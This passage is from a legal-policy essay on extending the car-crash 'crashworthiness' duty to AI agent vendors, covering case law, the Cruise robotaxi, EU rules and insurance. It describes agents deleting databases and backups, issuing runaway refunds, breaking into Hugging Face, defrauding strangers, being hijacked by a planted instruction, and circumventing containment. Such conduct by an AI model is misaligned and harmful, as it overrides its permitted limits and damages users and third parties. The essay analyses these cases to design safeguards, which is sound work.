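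Iowa has tried both approaches. In 1992 its highest court heard the case of a drunk passenger whose arm was injured when a Jeep with a removable top overturned. It held that his drinking was irrelevant unless it had helped cause the enhanced injury. The court overruled that decision in *Jahn*, partly because Iowa's legislature had told juries to compare fault in product cases and had made no exception for enhanced injuries. Comparing fault somewhat weakens a maker's incentive to design safer cars, because the maker pays less for the same bad design when its customers drive badly.

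A plaintiff's carelessness can also make the injury worse. In *Vizzini v. Ford*, a Third Circuit judge argued in a separate opinion that juries should hear whether the plaintiff had been wearing a seat belt. Awarding less to plaintiffs who had not worn one would give everybody another reason to do so.

### Aircraft, bystanders and a corn picker

In *Larsen*, GM argued that courts should not treat car makers as a special class. The Eighth Circuit agreed and held that the duty applied equally to all manufacturers. *Crashworthiness and Erie* (Tietz, Bushman and Podraza, 1989) reports that courts had extended the doctrine to motorcycles, snowmobiles and airplanes. The Third Circuit's *Barris v. Bob's Drag Chutes & Saf. Equip., Inc* (1982) dealt with safety equipment for racing drivers.

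One of the clearest examples of a duty to limit harm already under way comes from a case about a corn picker. An Iowa farmer reached into the machine to clear a blockage, and its rollers caught his glove and trapped his hand for about half an hour. He argued that the machine should have had an emergency shut-off that cut the power when something became caught. Iowa's highest court held in 1991 that the jury should have considered his claim for enhanced injuries. The shut-off could have reduced how long the rollers injured him (T in the severity formula), although it would not have stopped them from catching his glove.

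The duty can also cover people who never bought or used the product. In 1963 a federal court in Texas held that Chrysler owed no duty to a child who rode a bicycle into the protruding fins of a parked car. Ten years later, the judges in *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* cited *Larsen* and held that Volkswagen owed a duty to a child hurt by one of its buses. They also held that the company could have foreseen children playing around parked buses.

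### How much liability changed cars

Cars have become much safer since *Larsen*, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from liability. The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968, the year of the decision, so comparing cars before and after that year cannot separate their effects. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now issues the standards, estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million other injuries by the end of 2019. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion, against costs of about $1 trillion. NHTSA is assessing its own rules, and the total includes technologies that prevent crashes, such as better brakes, as well as those that reduce injuries.

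The total also includes safety equipment that makers would have installed without a federal requirement. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits to the requirements and the other 37%, about $6 trillion, to makers meeting the standards voluntarily. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this voluntary compliance, but so may competition for customers or a wish to get ahead of new rules. The benefits of liability could also exceed that 37%, because lawsuits could have improved features that no standard covered.

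The histories of two car parts suggest that regulation often came before court rulings. Collapsible steering columns, which might have helped Larsen, became standard on most 1967 models. This was before the *Larsen* decision but after congressional hearings had made legislation almost certain. Kahane writes in an evaluation for NHTSA that makers installed head restraints largely in response to a federal standard.

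Huddell's car had a head restraint, but his widow complained that GM had designed it badly. A regulator can require a part in every new car but is unlikely to anticipate every way of designing it badly. Courts can hold the maker liable for such flaws after somebody has been hurt, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the maker a reason to look for them earlier. How often makers did so is much less clear. *Aircraft Crashworthiness*, an engineering paper published in 1976, eight years after *Larsen*, predicted that the doctrine would affect how aircraft makers planned their products. This shows that engineers had noticed the doctrine, but not that it had made aircraft safer.

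## Whether liability law could require damage-limiting design for AI agents

When an AI agent physically injures someone, courts could apply the car makers' duty without much new law. But most of the damage in reported incidents involving agents has been financial, and US tort law, under which people sue for compensation when others harm them, often gives no remedy for purely financial loss. Legislatures would probably have to create one, unless judges extend liability further than they have so far.

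Very little legal writing applies crashworthiness to AI agents directly. The closest is *Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019), which proposes extending the doctrine to software in machines such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices. Choi starts from the fact that programmers can't guarantee error-free software. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, explains that however much a company spends on testing, its code may still contain a mistake so basic that it would appal a jury. Courts therefore have no good way to judge whether the company should have prevented the error. They can more easily check whether the company used known methods of fault tolerance, meaning designs that keep an error from doing much harm.

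Others doubt that the doctrine suits automation. Webb (2017), for example, discusses it among "outdated theories and tests" for self-driving cars. Choi also wrote before companies sold agents built on language models. Unlike an ordinary software bug, such an agent might look for a way around the code meant to contain it.

### The car rule applied to the online shop

Suppose the online shop bought its agent from a vendor that also hosts the shop's database. The standard product has no cap on refunds, and the agent's credentials can delete both the database and its backups. Under the car rule, the shop would have to show that the vendor could foresee a failure, that a safer design was feasible, and that the vendor's design made the loss worse.

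A vendor might argue that nobody could have predicted the unusual way its agent came to cause harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers this defence a serious hurdle for people injured by agents. Judges in some states, such as New York, look closely at the facts of a case before deciding whether the defendant owed any duty of care, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability at that stage, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska do so unless there are strong policy reasons not to. Abungu wants judges to ask only whether the general category of harm was foreseeable, such as physical injury from a misaligned or malfunctioning agent, and to leave the details to the jury. Abungu's reason is that agents are unpredictable partly because developers chose performance over interpretable designs.

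A duty to limit damage makes this dispute about foreseeability less important. GM had to foresee only that some of its cars would collide, not the particular collision that injured Erling Larsen. Likewise, the vendor does not have to foresee why an agent starts issuing wrong refunds. Six government agencies have told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, so a vendor can hardly call that possibility unforeseeable.

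The shop could also show that a safer design was feasible, since the refund cap costs only about $2,000 a year. For the database, it could cite Railway's off-site backups and delayed deletions. The vendor might reply that a cap would block honest refunds on busy nights, but that reply would be weak if staff could raise the cap with a phone call. The jury would have to decide whether the safer design was better overall.

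The added harm is often easier to measure than in a car crash, because software records every action. In the earlier refund example, the agent issued 14,400 refunds of $50 in one night. A $10,000 cap would have stopped it after the first 200. The table uses the losses from the earlier examples.

| Missing protection | Loss without it | Loss with it | Enhanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap of $10,000 a night | $432,000 | $6,000 | $426,000 |
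| Backup the agent cannot delete | $500,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |

If the vendor had supplied both protections, the shop would have no claim of this kind for the $6,000 or the $20,000, but it could still argue that the vendor trained the agent carelessly.

The harm from leaks is harder to measure. If the agent emailed 5,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, an access token limited to one customer's records would have protected 4,999 of them, but it would be difficult to put a price on each customer's loss.

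The shop would also have to show that the missing cap would have worked, even though the agent might have looked for a way around it. US civil juries generally decide whether this is more likely than not. If the jury thought the cap had a 60% chance of holding, the shop could recover the whole $426,000, but at 40% it could recover nothing. A vendor could therefore benefit from evidence that its agent is good at getting around limits. A court could prevent this by treating that ability as a reason to require a stronger limit, such as one the payment company enforces.

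### Cruise's robotaxi

The nearest real case is an October 2023 accident involving a robotaxi run by Cruise, GM's self-driving car company. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), the robotaxi's software misclassified its collision with her as a side impact and tried to pull over with her still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reached 7 miles an hour and injured her severely.

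The case resembles a crashworthiness claim because somebody else caused the accident and the robotaxi's design made the injuries worse. Mukherjee and Chang treat the robotaxi's behavior as a design defect, for which the reasonable alternative was a car that stops after a collision and stays where it is. In its guide for emergency services that same month, Waymo, a competitor, had described a vehicle that brakes to a full stop. The enhanced injury would be the harm the dragging added to the harm from the impacts, though doctors might find the two hard to separate.

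Mukherjee and Chang's evidence on foreseeability is less convincing. They argue that the danger was so foreseeable that it led to a federal recall of 950 vehicles, but the recall came after the injury. The car's sensors are better evidence, since they had tracked the pedestrian and detected the impact. A designer could have foreseen that somebody might be under or near a car that had just hit a person.

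Pulling over was safe only if the software had understood the collision correctly, while staying still did not depend on that. The shop's refund cap likewise works without a correct understanding of the situation. Both rules still carry risk. A stationary car, for example, can block traffic or cause another crash.

Cruise paid three penalties, of $112,500, $1.5 million and $500,000, all for incomplete or false reporting, not for the design. Regulators dealt with the design by other means. California suspended Cruise's permit, citing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the recall corrected the software.

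### When few companies use the safeguard

A vendor may also argue that its product was as safe as its competitors'. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio receiver, which would have allowed it to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device, and that courts decide what is reasonable.

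*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on the ruling to propose that AI developers be held to reasonable practice as well as industry standards. Abungu also notes that many courts have accepted that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care. Letting agents delete backups, for example, would not be reasonable just because most vendors allowed it.

The ruling has limits because it concerned radio receivers, which were cheap and worked. A vendor could fairly say that some containment research is not ready, such as Airlock, which performed poorly at scale, but it could not say this about a spending cap or a separate backup account.

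Ramakrishnan suggests in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that legislatures might impose penalties or extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe. These would apply if the developer had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. Each company would then have a reason to copy the most careful one, although a precaution that suits one product may not suit another.

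### Software, money and contracts

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially, which fits software awkwardly. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes courts struggling to apply terms such as "product" and "defect" in lawsuits over AI. In one of these, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in 2025.

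Judges increasingly ask whether a particular digital feature works like a safety mechanism or a control system, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), so they may not have to decide whether all software is a product. This approach suits damage limitation because a feature such as a refund cap is separate and has an obvious purpose. The ALI Adviser, a site about the American Law Institute's work, notes a difficulty with the Restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. That intention is clear for an airbag with set triggers but not for an AI model. A refund cap avoids this difficulty because its limit is explicit, so a $10,000 cap that allows $11,000 in refunds has plainly malfunctioned.

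Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly because it does not require a product. Product liability does not cover a company's internal use of its own models, such as the testing OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The rule against compensating purely financial loss is a bigger obstacle. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accountants' careless audit of a company, and New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence. US law still generally applies this rule unless the two sides have a contract or some other special relationship. The rule does not cover financial loss that follows from damage to the plaintiff's own property. The car rental companies that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would face the rule if they sued the model's developer.

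Ramakrishnan proposes a narrow exception under which developers would owe a duty of care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. For example, an agent might defraud a stranger to keep its user's business profitable. Ramakrishnan supports the proposal with a 2023 New York decision that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who committed the fraud.

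This exception might help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would not help the shop if its agent had simply misread the refund policy. Ramakrishnan considers a model that keeps entering somebody's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. Tort law now offers no remedy for that. To provide one, a court would have to create a duty modelled on the federal law against computer fraud.

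The shop's contract with the vendor may also block its claim. Rustad, writing about self-driving cars, notes that software companies use their licences to disclaim meaningful warranties and cap damages, and that product liability would prevent this. But when one business sues another over purely financial loss, a court will usually enforce their contract, so the shop should insist on a refund cap before it signs. The shop's customers have not agreed to the vendor's licence, so it should not limit their claims. They would still face the rule on financial loss.

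### Proof without opening the model

A plaintiff suing for negligence normally has to show what the developer did wrong. Showing this for an AI model requires experts, and many independent experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. Behaviour might count as clearly flawed if it would be a serious crime or intentional wrong when done by a person, or if it broke a definite safety expectation.

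Courts already let juries infer negligence from some kinds of accident, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that the doctrine was useful in lawsuits over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated.

The malfunction rule would help the shop most with a claim that the vendor trained or tested the agent badly. The shop needs the rule less for a claim about the missing cap, because the product's settings show it had none. The rule concerns the agent's behaviour, so it mainly strengthens the incentive for prevention.

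*Law Proofing the Future* also describes a standard proposed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all people and AI systems doing the same task. Because the standard measures harm rather than the number of errors, it would reward a vendor for capping refunds. Ramakrishnan objects that general-purpose models often have no natural comparison group. If nearly all doctors relied on one model for a diagnosis, comparing its errors with theirs would amount to comparing the model with itself.

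Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that tort law needs an overhaul, arguing that AI resembles traditional products in most respects and that courts have solved similar problems before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, they deal with uncertainty about whether a treatment changed the outcome. Extending crashworthiness to agents would be a modest change of the kind Herbosch favours.

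It may also be more realistic than strict liability, which the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose on AI. If he is right, people harmed by agents will have to point to something the company should have done differently, and a missing limit is easier to identify than a flaw in training.

### Which party should have set the limit

Several companies usually decide what an AI agent can reach, whereas a car maker controls the whole design of a car. Mukherjee and Chang suggest drawing a graph of everybody involved and giving each party's link a heavy, moderate or light weight. The weight depends on the goals the party gave the agent, the harm it could foresee and the safeguards it chose. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent starts sub-agents that copy protected material without telling the user. Most of the responsibility falls on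 the developer. If the user had told the agent to bypass access restrictions, the user's and developer's links would both be heavy. The graph organises the evidence well, but a court still has to choose the weights.

For damage limitation, a court could ask who controlled each missing limit. The table applies this to PocketOS.

| Party | Limits it controls | What was missing at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
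| Maker of the agent tool (Cursor) | Approval steps and default permissions | A block on the deletion request |
| Host (Railway) | Scope of tokens, deletion delays, backups | A delay, and ordinary backups outside the deleted volume |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | Which credentials the agent can find, extra backups | A recent backup elsewhere, and a token kept out of reach |

Anthropic, which built the model, is not in the table because it controlled none of these limits. A duty to limit damage would therefore often fall more on hosts and tool makers than on the model's developer, unless the developer also sells the agent.

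Under the Restatement, a warning does not replace a safer design if the maker could reasonably have removed the risk. Warning customers to keep their own backups might therefore not protect a host from liability. This rule favours safe default settings, which protect even customers who don't read the instructions.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

Jurors might divide fault differently, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found in November 2026. They recruited 199 people in the United States online, and each judged two of four invented accidents. In one of the four, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. The experiment had three steps:

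1. The mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into compensation, and divided it once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

In the first step, 69 of the 190 people whose answers qualified (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed it (73%), some of this blame later moved to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer. Part of that shift could come from people scaling up everyone's share equally. After allowing for this, blame still moved away from the deployer in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

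One person first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI system and 10% to the victim. When the AI system was excluded, the victim's share rose to 25%, so the victim could claim $75,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the deployer had taken on the AI system's share, the victim could have claimed $90,000.

Some of the legal rules in the third step had thresholds, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim with at least half the fault. Few answers changed enough to cross a threshold, only 10 of 258 under such rules and 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable for the whole loss without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help a victim. Joint liability would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 answers.

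The data-loss case matters most for damage limitation. After the second step, participants assigned the victim 41% of the fault on average. The researchers had written the case to make the victim about half responsible, so the figure does not show how jurors would treat a typical shop. Participants also decided without lawyers or discussion. Still, some jurors may see backups as the owner's job, and a shop suing its host over missing backups would have to overcome that view.

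### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU has gone furthest towards treating AI as an ordinary product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but does not have to prove carelessness. Companies responsible for the same damage can be jointly liable and cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

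The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, as long as the owner does not use the data for professional purposes. A family could claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but the online shop could not claim for its order database, because only individuals can claim and the database is professional data. A leak does not count as destruction or corruption.

The directive gives companies a reason to provide rollback. According to its introductory recitals, deleting data may cause no compensable loss if the owner can recover the data free of charge, for example from a backup. A company that can restore its customers' files may therefore owe them nothing for the deletion.

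The EU AI Act regulates design before anything goes wrong. It requires that people be able to intervene in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and stop them safely. These systems must also be robust, which developers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

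US legislators have proposed many AI laws but enacted few general rules. According to Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, some observers counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in 2025. One of the most relevant is the AI LEAD Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced that September. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Nguyen and colleagues reported in November 2026 that no US jurisdiction had yet enacted strict liability for AI products.

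The American Law Institute is also preparing principles on civil liability for AI. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that the project focuses on bodily injury and property damage. Courts may well follow the principles on robots and medical devices, but the principles may offer little help to a business that has lost only money.

### What regulation and insurance could add

Liability does little to limit disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. It can pay at most $1 billion, so its expected payment is $10 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year.

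| Precaution | Yearly saving in expected harm | Yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training that halves the chance | $50 million | $5 million |
| Containment that cuts the harm to $2 billion | $80 million | $0 |

Containment does more good in this example, but the developer gains nothing from it because a $2 billion disaster would still bankrupt it. The threat of bankruptcy therefore weakens the incentive to limit damage even more than the incentive to prevent failure. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruin may take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

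Regulators can require containment before a disaster happens. California and New York already require large developers to adopt and publish safety protocols against certain severe harms, including some that a model might cause without human oversight. A more specific rule could require separate backups or a tested way to stop an agent. But a regulator would struggle to choose the right cap on an agent's refunds for every shop, while a court can judge one shop's cap after harm has occurred.

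Insurers could adjust their prices to each deployment. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI deployments will trigger several kinds of liability, which companies could insure against. If the shop has a 1% chance of a bad night each year, the refund cap reduces its expected loss from $4,320 to $60. An insurer could then cut the shop's annual premium by $3,000, and both would gain even though the cap costs the shop $2,000.

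An insurer has an even stronger reason to require caps when many customers use the same agent. If one planted instruction affected 1,000 insured shops on the same night, the losses would be $432 million without caps and $6 million with them. However, liability insurance gives a company no reason to prevent harm it would never have to pay for. If the car rental companies have no legal claim, their losses won't raise anyone's premium.

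Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault compensation as another option. A fund would quickly pay people harmed by agents, without deciding who was to blame. That would help victims who cannot afford a long lawsuit. But vendors would have little reason to limit damage unless those with better safeguards paid less into the fund.

### Weak prevention and box-ticking

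A duty to limit damage could excuse weak prevention if it replaced the duty to avoid failures. Choi comes close to this by proposing that courts base liability solely on whether a maker built in adequate fault tolerance. Under that rule, a vendor whose agent failed on 100 nights a year would owe nothing if the refund cap limited each loss to $6,000. The shop would lose $600,000 a year, more than it lost on the single night without a cap.

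Car law avoids this problem because courts added a crashworthiness duty to the older rules. A maker that sells a car with faulty brakes is liable for the crash even if the seat belts work. Courts should keep both duties for AI agents.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A vendor could set the refund cap at $5 million, or keep backups in a separate account whose password the agent can read. Both might pass a checklist. A court would be harder to satisfy because it would look at how the protection performed, as the court did in the case over Benjamin Huddell's head restraint.

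It would be better for vendors to test the limits on their agents before anyone suffers a loss, as Jarmak recommends. Liability can discourage this testing, because a vendor that finds a gap creates evidence that a plaintiff could later use. Ramakrishnan warns that tort law in general gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, and suggests extra damages for developers that cause harm without having taken reasonable steps to investigate and disclose the risks. If the same rule applied to containment, a vendor that had never tried to break its own refund cap would pay more after a loss than one that had looked for gaps and reported what it found.
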